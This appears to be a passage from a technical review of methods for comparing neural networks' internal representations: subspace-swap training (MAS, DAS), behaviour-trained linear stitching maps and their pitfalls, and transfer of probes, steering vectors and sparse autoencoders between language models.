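If training used only swaps from network 1 into network 2, $Q_1$ would only be used to read a value from network 1. Any direction from which the count can be decoded would then suffice, even one that has little to do with how network 1 works.

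The example can be changed to show this. Suppose network 1's nuisance quantity is an idle copy of the count, always equal to it but with no effect on the output. A count of 5 gives the state (−1, 7), and a count of 3 gives (−0.6, 4.2). The second neuron's value is always 1.4 times the count, so dividing it by 1.4 always gives network 2 the right count. Yet the neuron mixes the count with its idle copy. Copying the neuron's value of 7 from the count-5 state into network 1's count-3 state gives (−0.6, 7), and the count along (0.6, 0.8) is then 5.24 instead of 5. The overshoot grows with the size of the change. A swap from a count of 1 to a count of 20 would leave network 1 with a count of 22.28, enough to produce two extra responses.

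A loss on swaps within network 1 penalises this error. The loss is zero if the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8), but also if it is the line along which the count and its copy rise together. The within-model pairing therefore excludes most mixtures, but it can't rule out one that moves irrelevant activity in step with the variable.

Swaps from network 2 into network 1 would also expose the overshoot, because they write to network 1 too. The within-model swaps add a check that doesn't depend on network 2. They insert coordinates from one of the network's own runs, whereas values from another network may lie outside the target's normal range. If a within-model swap fails, the problem lies in that network's subspace, not in the match between the two networks.

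Grant tried leaving out some of the pairings because researchers can often record from a brain but not insert activity into it, so training can use only swaps into the artificial network. This training taught the inaccessible system's matrix to read values well enough. In tests where both systems were artificial and the missing swaps could be checked, however, swaps into the supposedly inaccessible network did poorly, so a matrix that can read a variable can't necessarily be used to write it.

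Grant's remedy is an extra loss term that, like the activation-fitted baseline, uses recorded states with the variable values the swap should produce. It trains the swapped state to resemble one of them, both in distance and in angle. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 balances the extra term against the behavioural loss:

$$L = \lambda L_{latent} + (1-\lambda)L_{behaviour}$$

This recovered much of the lost accuracy between Multi-Object GRUs. It needs no gradients through the inaccessible network, but one can't verify that the learned directions have causal effects in that network without intervening on it.

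### Keeping the matrix orthogonal

Because $U$ is orthogonal, the blocks of coordinates are at right angles, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. Its inverse is $U^\top$, so mapping back to the original hidden space loses no information. Geiger and colleagues also point out that orthogonality lets the method rotate hidden states but not rescale them. MAS relaxes this only by allowing one overall scale per network.

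An ordinary gradient step would break the constraint, because adding a small correction to an orthogonal matrix generally produces one that isn't orthogonal. Both methods avoid this by training a different matrix. PyTorch, the software library they use, constructs the orthogonal matrix as the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix $S$, which satisfies $S^\top = -S$:

$$U = \exp(S) = I + S + \frac{S^2}{2!} + \frac{S^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

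The transpose of $\exp(S)$ is $\exp(S^\top) = \exp(-S)$, which is also its inverse, so $U$ is orthogonal for any such $S$. In two dimensions,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}0&-\theta\\\theta&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad U = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

so training adjusts a single angle. In general, the free entries of $S$ are the numbers below its diagonal, and gradient descent can change them however it likes.

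The exponential produces only rotations, not reflections, but this doesn't limit the possible swaps as long as at least one coordinate keeps its value from the target. Flipping the sign of that unswapped coordinate turns a reflection into a rotation without changing the result of any swap.

When $k$ is small, most of the matrix is unnecessary. Let the columns of $V_i$ be the $k$ unit-length, mutually perpendicular directions that the swap uses in network $i$. The whole intervention then reduces to

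$$h_i^{new} = h_i^{trg} + V_i\Big(\frac{a_j}{a_i}V_j^\top h_j^{src} - V_i^\top h_i^{trg}\Big)$$

Grant proves this for the case without scales. The swap subtracts the target's value along the chosen directions, adds the source's value, and leaves everything else unchanged. In the two-network example, it gives (3, 7) + (1, 0) × (5 − 3) = (5, 7).

The experimenter can therefore train only $k$ vectors and make them perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt procedure. The procedure takes the vectors in order, subtracts from each its components along the earlier ones, and rescales what remains to length one. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional variable in a 512-dimensional state, which requires about 1,024 parameters instead of roughly 262,000.

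The constraint doesn't guarantee that training finds the best rotation. Geiger and colleagues say that the starting matrix matters, so they ran several random seeds and kept the best result. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence against a shared variable, as it is for a linear map trained on behaviour.

### Training and scoring

Grant trained on 10,000 interventions and used another 1,000 each for validation and testing. He chose the swap points uniformly at random, excluding the start, trigger and end tokens. If the target was still in its demonstration phase, the counterfactual sequence continued with a random number of further demonstration tokens, keeping the total below 20. Training ran for 1,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. Each step averaged the gradients from all four pairings, with a batch of 512 interventions per pairing. Grant kept the matrices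 that did best on the validation set.

The hidden state to swap depends on the architecture. A GRU has one vector, but an LSTM has two, so Grant joined them end to end and rotated the result. In the transformers, Grant used the states after the first layer. Swapping at one position has little effect there, so a variant called Stepwise MAS swaps the chosen coordinates at every position from the first token up to the swap point. This gives the network a consistent set of altered states to attend to, but it no longer tests whether one state alone encodes the variable.

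Grant also used Stepwise MAS to compare language models, after fine-tuning copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on toxic or nontoxic text. No program specifies what such a model should write next, so the desired output was the tokens the source model generated after the swap point. The experiment therefore tests whether one model can continue another's text from the other's internal state, and does not test for any named variable.

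On the counting tasks, Grant measures IIA on held-out interventions separately for each direction and reports the lowest score. An average could hide a failure in one direction. For example, three directions at 0.98 and one at 0.30 would average 0.81, even though swaps in the fourth direction mostly fail and the variable is therefore not interchangeable everywhere. A linear-map baseline is scored only in the direction it was trained for, so the same score is harder to reach with the rotation method. Sampling error is small by comparison. With 1,000 test interventions, the standard error of an IIA is at most about 1.6 percentage points, although this doesn't include variation between training runs.

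### Comparing more than two networks

MAS needs one matrix per network, while one-way maps need a separate matrix for each ordered pair:

| Networks | MAS matrices, $n$ | One-way maps, $n(n-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 |

For ten 128-dimensional networks, one rotation per network takes about 81,000 free parameters, while one-way maps between every pair take about 732,000 if they are scaled orthogonal matrices like Grant's. Inverting each map to get the opposite direction would halve the number of maps, but the inverses would not have been tested during training.

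Using one rotation per network also makes the comparisons consistent with each other. The rotation for network 1 maps a value to the same shared coordinates whether the value is then transferred to network 2 or network 3. With separately trained maps, going from network 1 to network 3 through network 2 may give a different result from going directly. The shared coordinates are also a stricter requirement, since the same rotation of network 1 has to work for every other network.

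Computation falls less than the number of matrices does. If the loss still covers every pairing, ten networks require swaps in 100 directions, including one from each network to itself, and each swap requires a forward and backward pass through the target network. An experimenter could sample some of the pairings at each step. However, Grant trained on only two networks at a time, and so did not test whether one set of rotations can work for many networks at once.

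## Why a linear map can work when the variable is not shared

Grant found that a one-way linear map can transfer Count between two Same-Object GRUs, even though the rotation methods can't. This may be because the map computes the count from other activity, including activity that the source network never uses.

### The map in four blocks

Suppose for simplicity that the variable under comparison is all that affects behaviour. Rotate each network's hidden states so that the directions that affect behaviour come first and those of the behavioural null space come last. A source state is then a pair $(c_S, n_S)$, with a causal part and an irrelevant part, and a target state is a pair $(c_T, n_T)$. With centred states written as columns, every linear map from source to target has the form

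$$\begin{pmatrix}\hat c_T\\ \hat n_T\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}M_{cc}&M_{cn}\\M_{nc}&M_{nn}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}c_S\\n_S\end{pmatrix}$$

The first subscript gives the part of the target that a block writes to, and the second gives the part of the source it reads from. The target's behaviour depends only on the top row:

$$\hat c_T = M_{cc}c_S + M_{cn}n_S$$

If $M_{cn}$ is not zero, the map predicts the target's causal part from activity that has no effect in the source network. The bottom row overwrites the target's irrelevant part, so its entries do not affect the behavioural loss. A map fitted to activations has less freedom in the bottom row because it must also reproduce $n_T$, but it can still use $M_{cn}$ whenever $n_S$ helps to predict $c_T$.

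An ideal subspace swap looks like this in the same coordinates, with $\rho$ as the ratio of the two networks' scales:

$$\begin{pmatrix}c_T^{new}\\n_T^{new}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\rho\,c_S\\n_T\end{pmatrix}$$

It uses nothing from $n_S$, and the target keeps its own $n_T$. Training could instead find a direction tilted towards the null space, but the swaps within each network discourage this.

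To see how, take one causal and one irrelevant coordinate in the source network, and let the learned direction be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the causal one. Take two states of this network that differ by $\Delta c$ and $\Delta n$. A within-model swap along the learned direction changes the causal coordinate by

$$\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\,\Delta c + \sin\theta\,\Delta n)$$

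The swap is correct if this equals $\Delta c$, which simplifies to

$$\sin\theta\,(\cos\theta\,\Delta n - \sin\theta\,\Delta c) = 0$$

Either $\theta$ is zero or a half turn, which gives the same line, or $\Delta n = \tan\theta\,\Delta c$ for every pair of states. The second case is the exception already noted for MAS, in which the irrelevant coordinate changes in proportion to the causal one. This exception is narrow because the slope has to match the learned direction exactly.

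A one-way map doesn't have to meet this condition, because it never writes back into the source network. It can work even if it reads only the irrelevant coordinate, with $\theta$ at 90 degrees, as long as that coordinate predicts what the target needs.

Restricting the map to a scaled orthogonal matrix, as Grant does for his baselines, doesn't remove this freedom. If the two networks have the same width, orthogonality requires

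$$M_{cc}M_{cc}^\top + M_{cn}M_{cn}^\top = s^2I$$

and $M_{cn}$ can supply the whole sum while $M_{cc}$ is zero. In the plane, a quarter turn is enough to send the source's irrelevant coordinate to the target's causal one. What the orthogonal map loses is the ability to discard anything. Source activity that would interfere with the target has to go somewhere, so the target's null space needs enough room for it.

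### An idle copy of the variable

Suppose, as an invented example, that the source network again has an idle copy of the variable, so that its causal coordinate $c$ and null coordinate $n$ are equal in every state it ever produces. The target's causal coordinate should also equal $c$. Then any map

$$\hat c_T = \alpha c + \beta n, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

fits perfectly. The pseudoinverse solution picks the smallest weights that fit, which are one half each.

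At $c = n = 5$, this map gives 5. If $c$ rises to 7 while $n$ stays at 5, the source network behaves as if its value were 7, because $n$ has no effect. The map sends 6 to the target, so a change of 2 in the source moves the target by only 1. Raising $n$ alone to 7 doesn't change the source network's behaviour, but it also moves the target to 6.

| Weights on $c$ and $n$ | Fit to the data | Target's change when $c$ rises by 2 | Target's change when $n$ rises by 2 |
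|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | exact | 2 | 0 |
| ½ and ½ | exact | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | exact | 0 | 2 |

More recordings in which $c$ and $n$ are equal can't help, and neither can a held-out test set in which they are equal. Only states in which the two differ can help. Even with such states, a ridge penalty that is large relative to the variation in $c - n$ will keep both weights close to one half.

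Within-model swaps would rule out the case in the bottom row of the table but not the one in the middle row, the lockstep exception. A perfect idle copy is therefore a problem for both methods, although the rotation method can fail in fewer ways.

### A counter that never stores the count

Grant describes a hypothetical network on which the two methods would give different results. The network records the number of demonstration tokens on one axis, $z$. During the response phase, it counts responses nonlinearly along a second axis, $y$, and produces the end token when the state reaches a curved boundary. A third axis, $x$, has no effect on behaviour. The network never computes Count itself, because it only needs the location of the boundary.

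A linear readout can nevertheless recover Count, because in this network

$$\text{Count} = 2z - x$$

Since $z$ is the number of demonstrations, the formula implies that $x$ is the number of demonstrations plus the number of responses, so the idle axis counts all the tokens of either kind so far. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Sequence so far | $z$ | $x$ | $2z - x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 demonstrations | 3 | 3 | 3 |
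| 5 demonstrations | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 demonstrations, 2 responses | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 demonstrations, 1 response | 4 | 5 | 3 |

After five demonstrations and two responses, $2z - x = 10 - 7$ gives the correct Count of 3. A linear map can compute this and write it onto the Count axis of a target network that does keep a running count, and the target then continues correctly. In the block notation, $M_{cc}$ holds the weights 2 on $z$ and 0 on $y$, and $M_{cn}$ holds the weight −1 on $x$. A scaled orthogonal map can do the same with a scale of $\sqrt5$, the length of $(2, -1)$. Grant adds that this probably works only if the map can push everything else that matters in the source into the target's null space, because remnants of $z$ or $y$ would interfere.

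Now try to use the same readout inside the source network. Take the state after four demonstrations and one response, where $z = 4$, $x = 5$ and Count is 3, and swap in a Count of 5. The swap moves the state along the direction $(2, -1)$ just far enough to raise the readout by 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix}z\\x\end{pmatrix}^{new} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\5\end{pmatrix} + \frac{5-3}{5}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4.8\\4.6\end{pmatrix}$$

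The readout is now 9.6 − 4.6 = 5, as intended, but $x$ has no effect on the network's output. The network needs $z = 6$ to produce five more responses after the one it has already made. The swap moved $z$ only to 4.8, because part of the change went into $x$.

The example depends on $y$ encoding the number of responses nonlinearly. If $y$ equalled the number of responses, Count would be $z - y$, and both coordinates affect behaviour. Swapping in a Count of 5 at $z = 4$ and $y = 1$ would give $z = 5$ and $y = 0$, and the network would correctly produce five more responses. A rotation method could find this direction, so the two methods would agree. If $y$ is instead, for example, the square of the number of responses, no fixed weighting of $z$ and $y$ equals Count, so a linear readout has to use the idle axis.

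Even with nonlinear coding, the example rules out only a single direction for Count. Swapping $z$ and $y$ together would transfer both tallies, and the network could then produce the right number of responses, provided it stored Phase elsewhere. Grant generally gave the swap half of the smaller network's dimensions, which is plenty for two tallies. The hypothetical counter could explain a failure at that size only if its tallies were entangled with something the swap must leave unchanged, such as Phase.

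Grant offers the counter as one possible explanation and does not try to prove that the Same-Object GRUs work this way. The GRUs' plotted trajectories are loosely consistent with it, but many other mechanisms would produce similar plots.

### Function and representation in linear networks

The difference between what a hidden state contains and what the network does with it is easiest to prove for linear networks. Let $h = Wx$ be the hidden state and $y = Vh$ the output. If we replace $W$ with $GW$ and $V$ with $VG^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, the output stays the same for every input because $VG^{-1}GW = VW$, but the hidden states can look completely different. Two networks can also have the same $W$ but different $V$, so that their hidden states are identical but they compute different things. *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this separation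 of function and representation in linear networks.

It has a direct consequence for linear maps. Let the first layers of the source and target be $W_S$ and $W_T$. If the columns of $W_S$ are linearly independent, its hidden state keeps the whole input, and

$$h_T = W_TW_S^{+}h_S$$

holds exactly for every input. The second layers don't appear in this formula, so the map exists whatever the two networks compute. This is Lenc and Vedaldi's argument about invertible representations, except that here the perfect map is always a matrix.

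For example, suppose both networks receive two unrelated numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and keep both in their hidden states. The source outputs $x_1$ and the target outputs $x_2$. Copying the source's hidden state into the target gives a perfect result, although $x_2$ lies entirely in the source's null space. Here $M_{cc}$ is 0 and $M_{cn}$ is 1. Unlike the idle copy, this map works without any correlation between the causal and irrelevant parts, as long as the source's hidden state retains $x_2$.

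Nonlinear networks can discard information or store it in a form that a linear map can't recover, so a perfect linear map between two of them may not exist. How often a linear map succeeds between trained networks that don't share the variable has to be measured, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Joining networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built pairs of networks that they knew relied on different information. They trained copies of ResNet-18 on several versions of MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. In one version the label was the digit and the colour was random, and in another the label was the colour and the digit was random. A third contained only patches of colour. They then joined the networks with a behaviour-trained map, a convolution that mixes the channels at each image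 location, with batch normalisation on either side. They trained the map on images in which colour and digit always matched.

All of the networks, including the one trained on plain colour patches, could be joined to the digit network at every layer tested, with higher accuracy than the intact digit network had on the same images. Joining the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, from 97.8 to 99.5 percent, so the map did more than translate between representations.

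A colour network might still pass on some trace of the digit's shape. To exclude this, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the map only on colour patches, which contain no digits. The target network had been trained only on greyscale digits. The joined network reached 100 percent accuracy at every layer, compared with about 99 percent for the intact target on its own digits. The map had learned to turn red into one digit, green into another, and so on.

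They then replaced the source network with a random vector for each class, added noise to each vector to make a cluster of samples, and trained a map from these clusters into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also joined an ImageNet network to one trained to recognise ten birds by their songs, and the joined network had to classify photographs from ten ImageNet classes as the ten birds. The table gives accuracy in percent for joins before each of the five blocks of layers and before the final layer, with the target network's accuracy on its own task for comparison.

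| Source and target | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Intact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters into ImageNet network | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Photographs into birdsong network | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |

Linear algebra explains the right-hand side of this table. Put $k$ cluster centres in the columns of a matrix $C$ and their $k$ target points in the columns of $P$. If the centres are linearly independent, then $M = PC^{+}$ satisfies $MC = P$ exactly for any $P$. The last layer of ResNet-50 takes 2,048-dimensional vectors as input, and 1,000 random vectors of that size are practically certain to be linearly independent. A matrix can therefore assign each cluster to any class, and noise around the centres only matters if it is large enough to make the clusters overlap. At earlier layers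 the map can only mix channels, so this argument no longer guarantees success.

Smith and colleagues also think that clustering explains their results. When they widened the random clusters, accuracy on an MNIST target fell from 99.7 to 96.0 percent, a small drop in the direction this explanation predicts. In a more informative experiment, they joined a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. The map matched digits with these wrong labels well at later layers, although greyscale digits lost some accuracy at early ones.

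Counting is harder to align by fitting each state separately. In a 128-dimensional GRU, an affine map has 129 free parameters for each target coordinate. Quantities up to 20 give 20 possible demonstration states and 210 combinations of demonstrations and responses, so the map can't in general assign all 230 states independently and has to use some regularity in how they are arranged. That regularity can include an idle axis, as in the hypothetical counter, but success on counting still requires more structure in the source network than success with ten separate clusters does.

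Not every join worked. A network trained on ImageNet pictures with their textures scrambled, which forces it to rely on shape, reached at most 49.2 percent accuracy when joined to an ordinary ImageNet network, well below the target's 76.1 percent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the shape network separated its classes less well. They didn't run a rotation method on any of these pairs, so the results show how permissive the linear map is but not whether subspace swaps would have failed on the same pairs.

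### Maps that lead the target out of its normal range

Doubts about behaviour-trained maps began when Hernandez and colleagues joined mismatched layers of small ResNets. They trained all 16 versions with one or two blocks in each of four stages and tested all 256 ordered pairs. Each source layer fitted nearly every target layer that came earlier as a proportion of the network's depth, with accuracy close to 90 percent, although they had expected it to fit only one or two nearby layers. Maps from untrained networks mostly failed, so the maps alone weren't powerful enough to solve the task.

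They considered two explanations. The target may need only the class, which a late source layer still contains, or the map may give the target unusual inputs that happen to work, which they called hacking. To test for hacking, they measured how far the mapped states lay from the target's own states, and compared the result with that for maps fitted to activations. States from the behaviour-trained maps were usually further away, but the difference was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, and they drew no conclusion.

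Balogh and Jelasity tested for unusual inputs more directly. They trained a detector for each layer on the target's normal activations and tuned it to recognise activations from unrelated images. For behaviour-trained maps, the detector could separate mapped states from normal ones almost completely at most joins, even though the joined networks were usually about as accurate as the intact target. The exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another copy.

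Another test was a basic sanity check of whether each layer comes out as most similar to itself. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for this check and for the same-depth test between separate copies, with ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT). Guessing would give about 12.5 percent for ResNet-18 and 8.3 percent for the ViT.

| Measure of similarity | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT | Separate copies, ResNet-18 | Separate copies, ViT |
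|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a behaviour-trained map | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Accuracy with an activation-fitted map | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Error of the activation-fitted map | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |

The first two columns are surprising, because a layer joined to itself needs only the identity map. They probably make the behaviour-trained map look a little worse than it is. When many layers give nearly the same accuracy, a tiny difference decides which one counts as most similar. But near-ties between distant layers also suggest that the measure can't distinguish them.

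The four blocks explain part of the drift out of the normal range, since a behavioural loss does not constrain $\hat n_T$, but they may not explain all of it. Balogh and Jelasity started training from the activation-fitted map, and plain gradient descent would have left the components along strictly null directions unchanged. Some of the drift therefore probably happened along directions that do affect the output, which fits their account that the map fools the target into better accuracy.

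### What a successful map still proves

A successful map is still informative. If a fixed matrix lets the target behave correctly on held-out inputs, the source's hidden state must contain the information that the target needed, in a form that a matrix can pass on. In the hypothetical counter, $2z - x$ equals Count, so a map that transfers Count shows that Count can be computed linearly from the source's hidden state, but this doesn't mean that the source network uses Count.

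The information may also be less specific than the target's task suggests. A map from colour patches to digits shows that the source state identifies which of ten classes a patch belongs to, but not that the source represents anything about digits. Hernandez and colleagues argue that two representations that can serve similar purposes must in some sense encode similar information. That holds for the class label, but the colour experiment suggests it needn't hold for anything else.

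How much of the accuracy is due to the source also depends on where the join is. Smith and colleagues describe the map and the target together as a complex but fixed probe, meaning a tool for reading information out of the source. If the join is early in the target, many nonlinear layers follow it and can do much of the processing. Even an untrained ResNet-18 fed with colour patches joined to the greyscale digit network with 100 percent accuracy, because random layers preserve colour well enough to keep the classes apart. The untrained networks in the earlier study mostly failed as sources on ordinary photographs, so using an untrained source as a control is informative only when the task is hard enough that random layers can't keep its classes separate.

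Athanasiadis and colleagues attribute the colour results to ordinary stitching not testing for the models' invariances, which are the changes in input that leave a model's output the same. A digit network's output should stay the same when the colour changes, and a colour network's output should stay the same when the digit changes. The researchers also argue that training on outputs can be too loose and fitting activations too strict, and they propose functional latent alignment as a compromise.

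A behaviour-trained map can succeed even when the two networks do not share a variable, which makes its failures more informative. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that such a map can still provide evidence that two representations are not functionally similar. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, because a failure may only mean that training did not find a good map. The disagreement is partly about optimisation. If training starts from least-squares solutions, has enough data and still fails repeatedly, it is much less plausible that the source has the information in a linearly usable form.

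## What linear maps carry between language models

Researchers use linear maps between language models mainly to reuse a direction found in a small model's hidden states in a larger model, without repeating the work of finding it. The direction may be a steering vector, which changes what the model writes when added to the hidden state, or a probe, which detects whether a concept is present. In both cases the target model keeps its own hidden state. A few experiments have instead replaced the target's hidden state with one translated from the other model, and these have mostly failed.

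### Separate rules for steering vectors and probes

Suppose someone has fitted affine maps in both directions between a source and a target, with hidden states written as columns:

$$h_T \approx Mh_S + c, \qquad h_S \approx Nh_T + e$$

A steering vector $v$ is a change in the hidden state. If the source state moves from $h_S$ to $h_S + v$, the mapped state moves by

$$\big(M(h_S+v)+c\big) - \big(Mh_S+c\big) = Mv$$

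The offset cancels, so a steering vector goes through the forward matrix alone. A probe is a set of weights $w$ that turns a source state into a score, $w^\top h_S$. When only a target state is available, the reverse map has to supply the source state:

$$w^\top h_S \approx w^\top(Nh_T+e) = (N^\top w)^\top h_T + w^\top e$$

The target probe is therefore $N^\top w$, the source probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse matrix. The constant $w^\top e$ shifts every score equally, so it can change which examples pass a fixed threshold but not how they rank.

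For example, if a map doubles the first axis and halves the second, $M$ has 2 and ½ on its diagonal and $N$ has ½ and 2. The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) when mapped as a steering vector and (0.5, 2) when mapped as a probe. The cosine between these two vectors is 2/4.25, or about 0.47. The source state (3, 1) has a probe score of 4, and its image in the target, (6, 0.5), also scores 4 with the probe (0.5, 2). Using (2, 0.5) as the probe would give a score of 12.25. Steering the target along (0.5, 2) would also be wrong, because it corresponds to (0.25, 4) in the source, which is almost entirely along the second axis.

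If $M$ is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so $N^\top = M$ and the two rules agree. If $M$ is a rotation multiplied by a single scale, the two rules give vectors that differ only in length. The choice of rule therefore matters only for maps that stretch some directions more than others, which the maps in DAS and MAS do not do.

The fitted map includes an offset $c$, which is easy to add to a steering vector by mistake. Suppose $c$ is (10, 0) in the example. The opposite steering vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) should map to (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). With the offset, they become (12, 0.5) and (8, −0.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so steering towards a concept and away from it would push the target model in nearly the same direction. Chen and colleagues leave out the offset when they transfer directions.

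Linear maps can also transfer entire sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that writes it back into the hidden state. To apply a small model's SAE to a large model, one can map the large model's hidden state into the small model's space, run the SAE and map the result back. Multiplying out the matrices combines these steps into an ordinary SAE for the large model. Its encoder directions go through the reverse map, as probes do, and its decoder directions go through the forward map, as steering vectors do. The maps' offsets affect only the SAE's bias terms.

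The distinction between reading and steering exists even within one model. The simplest steering vector is the mean difference, the average hidden state on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A good probe also has to discount directions along which texts of the same class vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, constructed a series of directions between these two:

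$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance. A large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, and a small one adjusts strongly for the covariance. The series was tested on truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and steering effects were compared at settings with equal side effects on unrelated text.

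The best probes ranked a text with the concept above one without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect. So if a transferred probe steers the target badly, the map may not be the cause, because the probe might have steered the source badly too.

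### Transfer within a model family

Chen and colleagues fitted their affine maps to pairs of models from the same family, which share their training data. They trained the maps for both directions together, with a penalty if a round trip changed a state. To test the maps, they stitched each pair of models together in both directions. The table gives the resulting next-token loss in nats, where lower is better.

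| Smaller and larger model | Smaller, intact | Larger, intact | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models. This is fair for GPT-2, where the combined model does about as well as the smaller model alone, but generous for the Gemma pair, where it does worse than either model alone. The combined Gemma model's loss is 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the intact 9B model, which makes its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between) about 2.5 times as high. Mapping the 2B model's states to the 9B model's space and back gives a loss of 2.53, almost the same as the intact 2B model's. The mapped states therefore still contain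 nearly everything the 2B model needs, but the 9B model can't use it as well. The round-trip result is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the training penalty favors accurate round trips.

Without further training, the transferred SAEs worked better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. For Gemma, they left 21 to 42 percent of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, partly because directions from a narrower model can't span a wider model's space. They were more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, an SAE initialized with the transferred weights reached about 90 percent explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation, even counting the computation used to fit the map.

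Probes transferred well between the two Pythia models. On average over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the 70M model's hidden states was about as accurate on mapped states from the 160M model as a probe trained on the 160M model itself. Probes on a few transferred SAE features beat probes on random features on most datasets and, after retraining, did nearly as well as probes on features from the 160M model's own SAE.

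Steering was less consistent. For each of several European languages, Chen and colleagues computed a steering vector, the average difference between hidden states on that language and on English, using 100 paired examples. They transferred the vectors between the Gemma models in both directions and tested them on 163 English prompts. Averaged over languages, the transferred vectors made the target model answer in the intended language. But for individual languages, the transferred vector tended to work either about as well as the target model's own or hardly at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions had weaker effects.

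Individual features in GPT-2 showed a similar split. Features that respond to sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. One feature that normally turned off an attention head in GPT-2 small also turned off a head in GPT-2 medium, but it turned another one on as well. Testing a transferred feature only for its original effect can therefore miss new effects.

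Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for why an affine map might work at all. They suppose that models trained on the same data with the same tokeniser draw on one universal set of features, and that each model projects these features into its own smaller space. If both models activate the same features with the same strengths, their hidden states are

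$$h_S = P_S^\top u + b_S, \qquad h_T = P_T^\top u + b_T$$

where $u$ is the combination of universal features that the text activates, and $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the two projections. Recovering $u$ from the source and projecting it into the target gives the matrix $P_T^\top(P_S^\top)^{+}$ and the offset $b_T - P_T^\top(P_S^\top)^{+}b_S$. However, the pseudoinverse can only recover the part of $u$ that the source's projection kept. The formula is exact only if the target doesn't depend on anything the source has discarded, which is doubtful when the source is the smaller model.

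Their hypothesis includes an offset because it describes complete hidden states. An experimenter who applies the same map to a steering vector has to drop the offset, for the reason above.

Bello and colleagues tested the idea on SAEs trained separately on Gemma 2B and 9B. A least-squares map from one set of decoder directions to the other left less error than the same procedure applied to random matrices. The comparison depends on a given row representing the same feature in both SAEs, which separate training doesn't guarantee. They also steered the larger model with vectors transferred from the smaller one. In their example, a vector for dogs turned a passage about a new religion into one about a dog-catcher. They conclude that affine maps can preserve steering behaviour when vectors are transferred from small models to large ones.

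Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map to unembedding vectors, which a model multiplies with its final hidden state to score each possible next token. This meant they did not have to record any hidden states. They used the vectors of 100,000 tokens in both models, fitted the map by least squares with no offset, and applied it to steering vectors. They tested seven behaviours in Llama 3, including sycophancy and refusal, and toxic text in GPT-2. The Llama vectors came from the 1B and 3B models and steered the 8B model. Using questions with two possible answers, they compared, with and without steering, the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. They report that the vectors transferred.

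This is a little surprising, because an unembedding vector is a kind of probe. If the hidden states of two models are related by $M$ and the models give the same token scores, their unembedding vectors are related by the inverse transpose of $M$. A map fitted to unembedding vectors therefore follows the probe rule, and in the example above it would send the steering vector (1, 1) to (0.5, 2) instead of (2, 0.5). The method maps steering vectors correctly only if $M$ is close to a scaled rotation, at least for the directions that matter. The distinction between probes and hidden states is less sharp in GPT-2, which also uses its unembedding vectors to represent input tokens, where they act as hidden states.

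Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also moved interventions between language models. Sadeghi and Becker describe that work, together with Bello and colleagues', as using affine maps and autoencoders to transfer steering vectors between model sizes and across model families. Chen and colleagues cite Oozeer and colleagues' work for safety applications.

### Transfer between model families

Models from different families have less in common because they differ in training data, tokenisers and often architecture. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and mean differences between three models from different families. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts unrelated to the concepts, using the hidden state at the end of each text, and tested all six ordered pairs of models.

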